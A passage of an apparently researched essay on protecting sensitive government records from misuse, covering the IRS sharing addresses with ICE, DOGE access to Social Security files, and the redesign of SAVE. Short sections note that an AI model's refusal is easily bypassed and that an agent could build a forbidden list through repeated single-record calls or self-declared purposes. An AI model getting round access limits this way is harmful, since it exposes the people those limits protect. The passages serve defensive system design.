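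Deletion, unlike non-collection, protects people only if it happens in time. Officials in nineteenth-century Australia were willing to destroy individual census returns to keep them confidential. In the 1920s Ethelbert Stewart, the US commissioner of labor statistics, reportedly told a congressional chairman who threatened to subpoena company records, "You do, and I'll burn them first." But an agency can't delete records it is still using. The Census Bureau did not publish some of its detailed tables on Japanese Americans from the 1940 census until 1943. A rule requiring it to destroy names once the tables were done would have come too late for the events of early 1942, though it might have prevented the Washington list.

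After a successor takes control of the files, deleting them requires sabotage. In 1939, a Dutch official could have removed the religion entry from the population register by issuing an instruction. In March 1943, during the German occupation, members of the Dutch resistance disguised as policemen entered the Amsterdam population registry and set fire to the card index. They destroyed only part of it, and trains had been leaving for the camps since the previous summer. The Germans shot twelve of the men involved.

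One of the two main objections to leaving fields empty is that nobody knows in advance which field will become dangerous. Most persecutions have used a short list of categories such as race, religion, birthplace and mother tongue, but some regimes have targeted city dwellers or educated people, and no register can leave out everything that might identify them. The use of a field can also change greatly over time, as it did in Rwanda. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used its registration system to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, mainly to favour the Tutsi. The entry remained after the Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and after independence. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used information from the same system to help plan and carry out the killing of Tutsi.

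The other objection is that the data has benefits. In the United States and Britain, advocates for some minorities have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions on race and ethnicity, because programmes against discrimination need the figures. Where only statistics are needed, one compromise is a sample survey of households, which can measure a disadvantage without producing a list of everyone in the group. Another is to separate the records. One survey of sensitive topics split them into an anonymous data file, a file of identities and a "bridge" file that linked the two, and kept the bridge file abroad, out of reach of domestic courts. This is full architectural separation, since even a government that changed its own law would have needed help from someone outside the country to link the files.

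A benefits agency has less freedom than a statistical office, because it must know whom it is paying and where they live. But it may not need to keep the reason for every decision. In the invented case, the agency could check immigration status once, record only that the household qualifies, and delete the document and the status code. The remaining records would still reveal some information. For example, if people without lawful status can receive only emergency care, a record of emergency-only cover shows that they lack it, so the agency would have to look for indirect indicators like this as well as the status field itself. Some aid organisations have gone further and designed systems with no central list.

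New leadership could still order every household to fill in a new form that restores the question. That would take months and give journalists, lawyers and the families themselves advance warning. Some families would decide not to answer and might lose their benefits as a result, but they would at least know the government was asking.

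## Tax records: how the IRS gave addresses to immigration enforcement

Leaving immigration status out of a file does not protect people whose names the authorities already have. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a list of about 700,000 people under final removal orders. It asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for help finding them, because the IRS holds addresses for people who file tax returns.

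The IRS first refused ICE's requests as unlawful, but later sent it more than 47,000 addresses. Internal emails and a description of the software, made public through litigation, show how this happened. The IRS used an ordinary matching script rather than an AI model, and tax files are not a benefit system. But they hold many of the same details as benefit files, and the law protecting them is far stricter than the Privacy Act.

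### What section 6103 allows

Tax information was once a public record, and the executive branch decided who could see it. Congress changed this in 1976, after Watergate and the Nixon White House's attempts to harass people on its "enemies list". The Senate Finance Committee wanted tax information to have essentially the same privacy as papers in a person's home, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The rewritten section 6103 of the tax code made returns and the information in them confidential, with only Congress able to authorise exceptions. An agency cannot add an exception by publishing a notice, the way it can add a routine use under the Privacy Act.

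Confidentiality also protects revenue, because the tax system relies on people reporting their own affairs. In 1995 the IRS proposed a special taxpayer number for people who cannot get a Social Security number. It promised that the numbers were "intended for tax use only" and that section 6103 strictly prohibited disclosure to other agencies. Federal judge Talwani found in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026) that millions of noncitizens have since filed returns relying on this assurance, generating tens of billions of dollars in tax.

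Three of the exceptions concern crimes unrelated to tax. Under section 6103(i)(1), investigators need a court order to see what a taxpayer filed. Under (i)(5), they need one to use tax records to find a fugitive wanted on a federal felony warrant. Section 6103(i)(2) requires no court order for information the IRS obtained from someone other than the taxpayer, such as papers police seized in a raid. One clause extends this to the taxpayer's name, address and taxpayer number, even if they came from the return.

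The (i)(2) exception has these conditions:

- The head of the requesting agency, its inspector general or one of certain Justice Department officials must ask in writing.
- The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax periods, the criminal statute and the specific reason why the information is relevant.
- The IRS may give the information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation or proceeding.
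- Those officers may use it solely for that matter.

If a request meets every condition, the IRS has to comply. Deportation is a civil matter, so ICE may not use the exception merely to find someone and deport them. ICE relied mainly on a criminal statute that punishes people who wilfully stay more than 90 days after a final removal order.

An agency that must supply an address would seem to have little reason to ask for one, so for years the IRS staff manual stated that "requests for addresses only are invalid". The IRS deleted this policy on 17 April 2025.

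### How officials got past the refusals

ICE's first request, on 18 February 2025, covered Social Security numbers, relatives and internet address information as well as home addresses. An IRS official whom the Washington court calls P.W. directed the legal review. The IRS refused the request because it did not meet the statute's conditions.

On 7 April the treasury and homeland security secretaries signed a memorandum of understanding. It repeated the conditions of (i)(2) and also required ICE to give the date and case number of each removal order. The IRS agreed to check each request for "completeness and validity" and to return any that failed. Some IRS employees had left during the negotiations. The plaintiffs in the Washington case allege that the agency excluded senior people who opposed its new approach to data, including several acting commissioners, the chief privacy officer, two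 successive chief information officers and about 50 senior technology executives. Their allegation covers more than the dispute with ICE.

The IRS continued to refuse at first, even with the agreement in place. On 5 June ICE asked for the addresses of its "full alien population" of 7,615,279 people, saying it mainly wanted to add the most recent addresses to its data. The IRS rejected the request two days later. Talwani lists a second attempt on 24 June, for about 7.3 million records, which the Washington court treats as part of the same request. The reviewing lawyers, now under an official called A.D., found four things missing: a written request from the head of ICE, specific reasons, the identities of the officers on the cases, and an attestation that they would use the addresses only for those cases.

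Three days later, ICE submitted a new request for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. A.D. told employees not to send anything back without his approval. A Treasury official then called one of the employees and asked him to get approval from a different IRS official, A.M., who gave it the same day.

The refusals delayed the first transfer by almost six months, and by the end ICE was asking only for addresses, for about a sixth as many people as in early June. But the refusals were much easier to overcome than the census director's in 1940, which took a new director and an act of Congress. Treasury officials did not even have to dismiss A.D., because Section 6103 lets the treasury secretary disclose the records and none of the conditions in (i)(2) requires a particular lawyer's consent. They could have bypassed an AI model's refusal just as easily, whereas (i)(1) and (i)(5)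 would have required a judge's approval.

### The matching script

No one could check 1.28 million records by hand in a few weeks, so the IRS automated the work. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, examined the software in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026). Together with the court filings, its findings show roughly how the process worked:

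1. The IRS removed people who had not overstayed a final removal order by more than 90 days, since they could not have committed the crime that ICE cited.
2. The script rejected a record if the address field was blank or did not contain a five- or nine-digit number. American postal codes have five or nine digits, so it took any such number as a sign of a valid address.
3. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the script compared the number and the name with IRS records. If they matched and the tax account had recent activity, it returned the person's last known address. It did not compare the address ICE had supplied with the one on file.
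4. If ICE had supplied no taxpayer number, the name and address both had to match exactly.

On 7 August 2025 the IRS sent ICE 47,289 records, covering about 46,965 people by TIGTA's calculation. Those people made up less than 4 per cent of ICE's list. The taxpayer-number route produced 42,695 of the matches, or 90.3 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The exact-match route produced the other 4,594.

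TIGTA illustrates what passed the address filter with these examples, altered to hide real details:

- "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED USA, TX, 999990000"
- "REFUSED TO PROVIDE U.S. ADDRESS SAN ANTONIO, TX, 111110000"
- "12345 MAIN STREET HOMETOWN, TX"

The first two contain nonexistent postal codes. The third has no postal code at all, but its five-digit house number satisfied the filter.

The script was much stricter about spelling. On the exact-match route, "AVE" did not match "AVE." and "STREET" did not match "ST". On the taxpayer-number route, "JOHN MICHAEL DOE" did not match "JOHNMICHAEL DOE". These failures accidentally kept some people's addresses from ICE. A language model would probably have found more people, because it could easily recognise that "STREET" and "ST" mean the same thing. It could also recognise that "refused to provide" is not an address, but that would protect someone only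 if the IRS had told it to reject such records.

The IRS estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5 per cent of the people it matched, or fewer than 2,400. A better filter would have stopped only those disclosures. In most of the other taxpayer-number matches, ICE's entry presumably looked like a real address. The larger fault was in the procedure's design, because the script never checked whether the address belonged to the taxpayer.

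The same thing happened to the other conditions. Each became something that ICE could satisfy once for the whole list, or that nobody checked.

| Condition in section 6103(i)(2) | What happened in the 2025 transfer |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer's name and address | On the main route, a name, a taxpayer number and any five or nine digits in the address field |
| Officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case | One ICE official for about 1.28 million cases |
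| A specific reason for each disclosure | No individual reasons |
| The tax periods concerned | The request did not state them |
| Use solely for the criminal case | The agreement required ICE to attest to this |

The address condition probably makes investigators show that they know which person they are looking for. A name alone is often not enough to identify someone. Almost half of Korean Americans, for example, have one of three surnames, according to evidence in the Massachusetts case. A matching taxpayer number reduces the risk of finding the wrong person, but Congress did not offer it as a substitute for an address.

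At a court hearing in October 2025, a government lawyer told the judges that the IRS would not respond to a request without the taxpayer's name and address, but it had already responded to such requests in August. TIGTA raised the problem with IRS officials in November and December, and the agency confirmed it by checking the records manually. The IRS told the Department of Homeland Security on 23 January 2026, and the government informed the courts on 11 February. As with the Census Bureau's postwar denials, the government's lawyers may not have known that the safeguard had failed. The failure was discovered only when an inspector with access to the data found it, after ICE had held the addresses for months.

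### The agreement and the procedure in court

Three lawsuits produced five main rulings on different questions. All five are preliminary, meaning the judges decided who was likely to win and whether to restrain the government in the meantime.

| Date | Court and case | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court in Washington, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Was the IRS sharing addresses lawfully in practice? | Probably not, so the IRS may share only in strict compliance with (i)(2) |
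| 5 February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts, *Community Economic Development Center* | May ICE use the addresses it already has? | No |
| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, *Centro* | Is the April agreement lawful as written? | Probably, so no injunction |
| 26 February 2026 | District court in Washington, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | What does the IRS's admission about the addresses show? | It confirms thousands of unlawful disclosures |
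| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Is the procedure that the IRS used lawful? | Probably not, so the November injunction stands |

The government won *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, which immigrant organisations had filed in March 2025, after newspapers reported ICE's first request and before the agreement existed. The organisations argued that the IRS could release an address only along with other information. Edwards (2026), writing for three appeals judges, called the statute's text "crystal clear". For the purposes of (i)(2), an address does not count as information from the taxpayer, so the IRS must release it in response to a valid request.

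Some legislative history supported the organisations. A 1982 conference report stated that Congress intended to protect names and addresses unless an agency was also asking for other information. Edwards replied that a committee's intention could not override plain text, and cited a 1981 Senate report on draft registration that supported the opposite reading. He gave little weight to the IRS's old manual because it did not have the force of law. The ban on address-only requests was an agency policy, although it had looked like part of section 6103, so the new leadership could drop it without asking Congress.

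Edwards added that the exception did not allow "freewheeling disclosure" and declined to rule on what the agencies did after signing the agreement. The judges expected the IRS to keep its promises about addresses.

*Center for Taxpayer Rights* concerned the IRS's actual sharing of addresses. The Center gives legal help to low-income taxpayers. On 20 August, 13 days after the transfer, it asked the court to halt the sharing. The government argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. The Center had evidence that immigrants were staying away. It had held a tenth as many events as the year before, and its cases for clients with the special taxpayer numbers had fallen from 14 to one. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted this as an injury.

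Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had probably broken the law in several ways. The most obvious concerned who received the addresses. ICE had named only one official, the assistant director of its enforcement division, as "personally and directly engaged" in about 1.28 million investigations. At one minute per file, reading them all would take him more than ten years of full-time work. The government argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that began with "a high-level view of agency data". Kollar-Kotelly held that the phrase covers people who work on the substance of a case, not someone who passes information on. She also found that the IRS had changed a longstanding policy without explaining why or considering the people who had relied on it.

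The IRS made its admission about the addresses while the government was appealing. On 26 February, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the admission confirmed her finding that the agency had disclosed thousands of addresses without first establishing that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's own address. *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026) puts the number of violations at about 42,000, which corresponds to the 42,695 taxpayer-number matches. The IRS's own estimate is much smaller because the agency counted only entries that looked incomplete.

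On appeal, the government described the faulty disclosures as a mistake in carrying out the policy. This mattered because general administrative law lets courts review an agency's final decisions, and *Centro* had held that the agreement was not a final decision. Judge Patricia Millett, who had also sat on the *Centro* panel, rejected that description at the hearing. She told the government's lawyer that the IRS's declaration was "documentation of the very policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

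The panel agreed with her on 8 September. It ruled that the matching procedure was a final decision in its own right because it departed from the agreement. It also found that the procedure probably broke the law by not requiring ICE to supply any address for the taxpayer and by not limiting disclosure to people working on the case. The judges wrote that the script accepted "any random five or nine digits", according to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. The ruling is useful for anyone challenging an automated system, since an agency cannot necessarily defend its software by pointing to a lawful agreement that the software does not follow.

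The government also complained that the injunction hampered criminal investigations. The judges called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court" and found that the government has no legitimate interest in breaking the statute to investigate crimes. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes their closing warning that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure.

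### Addresses that ICE already had

Kollar-Kotelly's injunction came 106 days after the transfer. It bound the IRS but not ICE, which was not a party to the case. The plaintiffs had asked her to make sure ICE destroyed the addresses. She ordered the Treasury to tell ICE to restrict access to them and, once it had finished using them, to return them or make them unreadable.

An earlier injunction would have been hard to get. When the *Centro* plaintiffs first went to court, the judges could examine only the plans and then the agreement, which followed the statute. The flaws were in ICE's request and the IRS's software, and the courts learned of them only after the IRS had disclosed the addresses. The injunction now partly fixes this by requiring the IRS to give notice before it discloses more, which it can do under seal to avoid alerting suspects.

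The Massachusetts plaintiffs sued ICE as well as the IRS. They also challenged the sharing of Social Security records, but Talwani found too little evidence about that sharing to issue an order. According to ICE's declarations to her, a technology unit compared the tax data with the list of people under removal orders, found about 33,000 updated addresses, and made the data available to an analysis team on the day it arrived. Neither unit was investigating the people concerned. By the time of the declaration, the data was on the government computer of an unnamed "lead architect", and ICE reported that only this person had access "at this juncture". ICE planned to load the addresses into its databases later, with tags restricting their use to criminal investigations.

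Talwani doubted that ICE could keep such a restriction, because the same officer who looks into a suspected crime also decides whether to recommend prosecution or simply deport the person. Once the officer knew the address, no tag could prevent them from using it for deportation. Access control based on purpose generally has this weakness, since software can check who opens a record but not what they do with the knowledge. Her order of 5 February 2026 therefore barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, copying, using or relying on the data at all.

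ICE also had a poor record of protecting tax information. The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards in November 2023, and some of the problems it found were still uncorrected when it sent the addresses. TIGTA reports that ICE missed three deadlines for submitting plans to correct them. When ICE submitted one in July 2025, it told the IRS that it instructed staff not to receive tax information directly. ICE received the 47,289 records the next month. The IRS scheduled a new inspection for April 2026, but it did not take place because a partial government shutdown had sent the responsible ICE team home.

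The two injunctions have limited the damage. The IRS had committed to sending ICE more addresses on a monthly or regular basis, but by June 2026 it had told TIGTA that it had shared no more data under the agreement. ICE and Homeland Security also confirmed they would not use the data while the lawsuits continued. But most of what outsiders know about how ICE handled the addresses in the six months before Talwani's order comes from ICE's own declarations.

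The government has appealed that order to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts. In its June 2026 brief, it argued that the order was hindering criminal law enforcement, according to Sikes (2026) in *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*. In August it added that the plaintiffs' injuries were speculative and that the plaintiffs had misread the tax code, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS ICE Data Sharing*. At the hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target almost anyone's private returns, as Law360 reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court had not ruled by the start of December. If the government wins, no court order will directly bar ICE from using the addresses, even though the D.C. Circuit has found that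 the IRS probably disclosed them unlawfully.

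## Social Security records: access controls under new administrators

The IRS handed over addresses despite a strict statute. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits to about 70 million Americans, relied more on its own rules about which employees could open which records. Unlike census or tax files, its records are fully a benefits system. In February 2025, career officials managed to hold staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to those rules for about a week.

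### Roles and purposes

Most organisations control access by role. An administrator defines roles such as caseworker or fraud analyst, attaches permissions to each, and assigns every user one or more roles. A permission combines an action with a set of records, for example "read single files in district 12". When someone sends a query, the software checks whether any of their roles permits it, but not why they sent it.

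Purpose-based access control also restricts data by the reason for using it. Designers give each field a list of permitted purposes, and staff must declare a purpose with every request. If a query uses both an address and an immigration status, the software allows it only when the declared purpose is on both fields' lists.

Suppose the official in the invented case sends the request for addresses by immigration status to a system with role-based access control. The official's "senior manager" role gives access only to monthly totals, so the software rejects the request. The "fraud analyst" role gives access to every file in the country. An administrator assigns the official that role, and the same query succeeds a minute later.

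Under purpose-based control, suppose the agency's table looks like this:

| Field | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|
| Current address | Send letters; review eligibility |
| Immigration status | Review eligibility |

If the official declares "locate for removal" as the purpose, the software blocks the request because that purpose is not on the list for addresses or the list for status. It also blocks "send letters", which is allowed for addresses but not for status. "Review eligibility" is on both lists, so the official can declare that instead and receive every address.

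The requester declares the purpose, and software can check the stated purpose but not the intention behind it. An agency can make a false declaration harder by requiring the number of an open case and checking that the requester is working on it. That would stop a curious clerk, but a new minister could order an eligibility review of every household with a non-citizen. The order would open a case on all of those households at once, and the review might even be genuine.

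The official can also avoid lying, because the system's operator edits the table. An administrator can add "locate for removal" to two rows in a few seconds. Some agencies require a second administrator to approve such edits, which is a good defence against one rogue employee but offers little protection against someone who employs both administrators.

### The agency's rules

Social Security's written rules were good by ordinary security standards. The fullest account of them is federal judge Ellen Lipton Hollander's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in a lawsuit by unions and a retirees' group against the agency. Managers had to give each employee the least access the job required, and only for a specific need. They also had to separate duties, so fraud analysts searched for suspicious patterns in less detailed data, and investigators opened individual records after the analysts had flagged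 them. Programmers who wrote benefit software could not normally change live records, and an emergency exception expired within 24 hours. Supervisors rechecked their staff's access about every 30 days, and nobody could certify their own access.

The government said that 30 to 40 employees in the office for financial policy and program integrity had access as broad as the DOGE team later received. The whole agency had about 57,000 staff.

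These rules guard against careless or corrupt employees. Each approval went to someone higher up, ending with the commissioner. Hollander noted that there was "no supervisor to override his decision" to show that the decision to admit the DOGE team was final and that a court could review it.

### How the DOGE team got in

Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Tiffany Flick, then the agency's acting chief of staff, who had worked there for almost 30 years. The government did not rebut her sworn account.

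Michael Russo, whom Flick describes as a DOGE associate, became chief information officer, the post that oversees grants of access, on 3 February 2025. He asked to bring in a software engineer, Akash Bobba. On 10 February, under pressure from the DOGE manager Steve Davis and others, the agency swore Bobba in by telephone at about 9 p.m. Flick decided to give Bobba an anonymised, read-only copy of the Numident, the master file of Social Security numbers. It contains details from people's applications for a number, such as their birthplace, citizenship and parents' names. Outside auditors worked with anonymised copies in the same way.

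Staff had prepared the copy in a hurry and it had faults, but Russo did not wait for them to fix it. He got an opinion from the federal chief information officer, a presidential appointee, that he could give Bobba access to all the agency's data, and said that Bobba needed "everything, including source code". The acting commissioner, Michelle King, asked why the work required so much access and received no answer. On 16 February the White House emailed her that the president had named Leland Dudek acting commissioner, and she and Flick both left. Dudek was an adviser in the agency's anti-fraud office, and Flick understood him to be on administrative leave when he was named.

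On 19 February Russo asked Dudek in a memo for access to identifiable copies of the Numident and the main benefit files. Dudek replied the same day, "Yes, please proceed." In nine days, the new leadership had instructed staff, replaced those who objected and changed the settings, without altering the law or the access-control software.

The later requests show that requiring a stated purpose can do little to restrict access. On 14 March a team member asked for data identifying beneficiaries and their application documents, saying he was investigating fraud, waste and abuse. The next day another asked for non-citizens' detailed immigration status through Homeland Security's status-checking system, again to detect fraud. None of the projects Dudek had described concerned fraud by immigrants. On 17 March three members asked for claims data "to understand how many people request SSI benefits",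 for which a single total would have been enough. Dudek approved each request on the day he received it.

The government argued that President Trump's executive order had told the teams to modernise federal technology, and that nobody could modernise a system or investigate payments without seeing the records. It also argued that the Privacy Act does not require employees to write down why they need a file. Dudek added that anonymising such large files was slow, made it impossible to match names, and would probably still leave people identifiable. The technical point has some merit, but a few days earlier he had told the court that one team member would start with anonymised totals and open individual records only where something looked wrong, which was the agency's normal method. The government's lawyer conceded that anonymisation was possible, though burdensome.

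### What the courts decided

On 20 March 2025, Hollander issued a temporary order barring the team from identifiable records, except for particular ones where a member explained in writing why anonymised data would not be enough. This largely restored the agency's old rules, though they were now imposed by a judge instead of the commissioner. She replaced the order with a preliminary injunction on 17 April, after finding that the team's access probably violated the Privacy Act because the government had shown no real need for it.

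On 30 April, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, refused to suspend the injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that the access exceeded that of all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June, with three justices disagreeing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*. The injunction and the order before it had kept the team out, at least on paper, for 11 weeks.

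The full Fourth Circuit decided the appeal in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) on 10 April 2026. Nine of the 15 judges held that the plaintiffs could probably show a real injury, even if nobody had misused or published the data. The government had argued that people who let some agency employees see their files cannot be harmed when other employees see them. Heytens answered that it matters who in an office reads a private record, and gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor.

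A different group of nine judges then threw out the injunction. Heytens and two others reasoned that the harm might be repaired later, through damages or an order to destroy whatever the team had taken. Wilkinson and three colleagues thought the Supreme Court's action had settled the matter for now. As a result, no ruling that the access was unlawful is in force, but no court has ruled it lawful.

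### What the government admitted

Three months before that decision, on 16 January 2026, the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", which a lawyer for the plaintiffs forwarded to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). The government maintained that officials had believed their statements were true when they made them.

| What officials told the court in March 2025 | What the government added in January 2026 |
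|---|---|
| The agency had revoked the team's access to personal data as of 24 March | One member searched the Numident that morning, four days after the court's order. Access ended at about noon |
| DOGE's central office had never had access to the agency's systems | The agency stands by this. But on 3 March a team member copied Steve Davis on an email to Homeland Security, with an encrypted file that the agency believes held names and addresses of about 1,000 people |
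| A list of the systems open to the team | The list was incomplete. It left out a shared workspace and a tool that could connect to other data, among others |
| The team's overall goal was to detect fraud, waste and abuse | One member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states |
| The agency controlled and tracked access to all its systems | From 7 to 17 March members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for storing its data |

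The agency had also twice given a team member access to personal data after the court's first order. One grant lasted a week, and the member never used it. The other gave access to a call-centre profile for two months, and the agency does not know whether the member looked at personal data.

The Cloudflare admission weakens Heytens's reasoning for vacating the injunction. An order to destroy data works if a small group of known employees has it, as the earlier evidence suggested. The agency now says it cannot determine what the team put on Cloudflare or whether it is still there. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but held that the appeals court had to judge the injunction on the evidence Hollander had at the time.

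Social Security learned of the voter agreement only in November 2025, during an unrelated review. Bisignano (2026), the commissioner since May 2025, told the Senate Finance Committee that the signer was the agency's acting chief information officer, though his letter does not make clear whether the man held that post when he signed. If he did, the official in charge of everyone else's access had made a data agreement with a political group without telling the agency. Bisignano wrote that a search of emails and hardware had found no evidence that any Social Security data reached the group. He also listed new controls, including alerts when someone sends out personal data, and noted that the people responsible had left in June 2025. The new controls may well be better, but they are still under the commissioner's authority, as the old ones were.

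Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents the plaintiffs, later obtained a redacted copy of the agreement. According to its *Investigating Data-Sharing of Americans' Sensitive Information*, the agreement limited the use of the voter data to political activity, elections, redrawing electoral districts, or purposes specifically authorised by law. These terms did restrict how the data could be used, but they have no place in a pensions agency. The released records also include what appears to be the 3 March email that sent an investigative branch of ICE a file on 971 beneficiaries for matching against Homeland Security's data.

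### What whistleblowers allege

The most serious claims remain unproven. Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged in a complaint on 26 August 2025 that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the Numident in an Amazon cloud environment without the usual security approval. He resigned three days later, according to Ithildin's *Social Security Administration*, an anonymous online compilation.

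A second, unnamed whistleblower went to the agency's inspector general in January 2026. According to the whistleblower, a former DOGE employee said he had the Numident and the agency's death file, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and planned to use them in a private-sector job. AFSCME (2026), the public employees' union that is the lead plaintiff, presented the claim to Hollander on 10 March, the day the Washington Post published it. The inspector general is investigating. Wilkinson fairly objected to any judge giving weight to an unsubstantiated report before the government had a chance to answer it. But if the claim is true, none of the agency's access rules can control how those copies are used.

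The lawsuit is now the most likely way to find out. In April 2026, Judge Hollander allowed the plaintiffs to start gathering evidence (Hollander, 2026). The government asked her to reconsider, arguing that the case was moot because the Social Security Administration no longer had a DOGE team (Social Security Administration, *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted*, 2026). She refused on 26 June (Hollander, *Order*, 2026).

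### Sharing with ICE

While courts considered who inside the agency could see the files, its leaders also agreed to share data outside it. *Reported*, an entry in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's record of federal policy changes, cites a New York Times report that the agency agreed in February 2025 to give ICE the last known addresses of 98,000 people. Officials had reportedly turned down similar requests during Trump's first term because of privacy concerns.

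Under an arrangement set out in a letter of 27 August 2025, ICE would send Social Security a request each month covering about 50,000 immigrants. For each person it matched, Social Security would return aliases, address, birthplace, phone number, email address, bank details, relatives and internet addresses. ICE could ask about more people every month than the IRS matched in its only transfer, and would receive much more information about each person matched.

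The letter came to light in the Massachusetts lawsuit that also challenged the tax transfers. On 27 January 2026 Judge Talwani declined to issue an injunction against Social Security. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, she found too little evidence that the agency had shared tax information with ICE or was likely to. An agency declaration said no tax information had yet gone to ICE despite the August letter, and nothing showed that the addresses reportedly sent in February had come from tax records.

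The legal protection for each field in Social Security's files depends on where the data came from. Section 6103 protects data derived from tax returns. Only the Privacy Act, which is weaker, protects an address that a pensioner gave at a benefits office, even if the same address appears on a tax return. Talwani's finding concerned tax information, so it does not establish that ICE received no other data or that sharing other data would be lawful.

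In February 2026, WIRED reported that managers had told staff at some local Social Security offices to give ICE the dates and times of people's appointments if agents asked. The Empire Justice Center's *Privacy Concerns Deepen as SSA Shares Appointment Data with ICE* notes that the instructions were reportedly verbal and that the agency has not publicly acknowledged them. The instructions would contradict the agency's written policy, under which local staff may not disclose information to ICE and must forward written requests to the privacy office at headquarters.

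An appointment record can be more useful to agents than an address, since it shows where a person will be at a particular time. Access controls offer almost no protection for this information because clerks must be able to read the appointment calendar and could pass on the details by telephone.

A successor who can change records can also use a benefit system against people without disclosing anything. In April 2025, newspapers reported that Social Security had entered living immigrants in its death file to push them to leave the country. Banks and employers rely on Social Security numbers, and people listed as dead can lose the use of theirs. In its first access memo, DOGE had asked only to read data. Nine days later, a team member proposed a test that would mark 100 number holders as dead on the grounds that they were implausibly old. Dudek approved the test.

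### Permissions for AI agents

The DOGE staff used ordinary database accounts, but designers of AI agents are adopting the same kind of access control. An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as small programs that search a database or send a letter. In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, Hahn and Alva (2026) argue that a purpose written in a privacy notice is too vague to govern such a system, because "assist the user" could permit nearly anything. They want engineers to restrict which tools each agent can call, which datasets it can retrieve, which memories it can use and whether it can move data between contexts. Some actions would need a person's confirmation.

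In the invented agency, the assistant might have one tool that opens a single file by case number and another that drafts a letter to that household, but none that searches by immigration status. Even if the model tries to comply, it cannot run that search, however the official phrases the request. This is more reliable than a model refusal, which depends on the model recognising the official's purpose.

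The tools also need limits on volume, because an agent can build the list by calling the single-file tool repeatedly. If the software allows each account 200 files a day, one account would need about 27 years to get through 2 million households, but 500 accounts could do it in 20 days.

Engineers also have to decide whose permissions the assistant uses. If it logs in to the database under its own account with access to everything, the database cannot apply the official's narrower role. It is safer to pass the official's identity along with each query. The assistant could also weaken a purpose field, because it would probably fill the field in from the wording of the request. An official who began a request with "for an eligibility review" would then have declared a purpose without choosing one from a list.

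Hahn and Alva write mainly about companies and do not discuss who may change the limits. The list of tools is usually a settings file. If the agency runs the software, its administrator can add a search by immigration status in an afternoon. If a vendor hosts the tools, the agency needs the vendor's help to add one, but only for as long as it keeps that vendor. Another option is to require a court or an independent regulator to countersign every new tool. That body could use remote attestation to check whether the agency was running the approved list.

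Even that would restrict only the assistant. For the limit on tools to work, the outsider would also have to countersign new database accounts, because the DOGE team got its data when the acting commissioner gave it access to the agency's data warehouse.

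## SAVE: a benefits check rebuilt as a citizenship database

The DOGE team reached Social Security's files from inside the agency. In May 2025 the agency also connected one of those files, the Numident, to Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system that state and local offices nationwide can query. Benefit offices had used SAVE for decades to check applicants' immigration status. After the rebuild, an election office could use it to check the citizenship of every voter on its list.

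SAVE matches records by fixed rules and is not an AI model. In its main new use, a SAVE reply can lead to a voter losing their registration or to a criminal investigation. Unlike the IRS's address-sharing, this use does not give immigration officers anyone's location, because the data Social Security returns includes no address.

### One applicant at a time

Congress ordered SAVE in 1986 so that offices could verify the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an office generally asked about one applicant and supplied a number that immigration authorities had given that person, such as an alien registration number. SAVE searched DHS's immigration records and some State and Justice department files, then returned the person's status. The office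 then decided whether the applicant qualified.

Federal, state, local and tribal agencies could use SAVE by signing an agreement that stated their purpose, which did not have to involve benefits. States have used SAVE to check voters since 2005, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), and the system carried out 24.7 million verifications of all kinds in fiscal year 2024.

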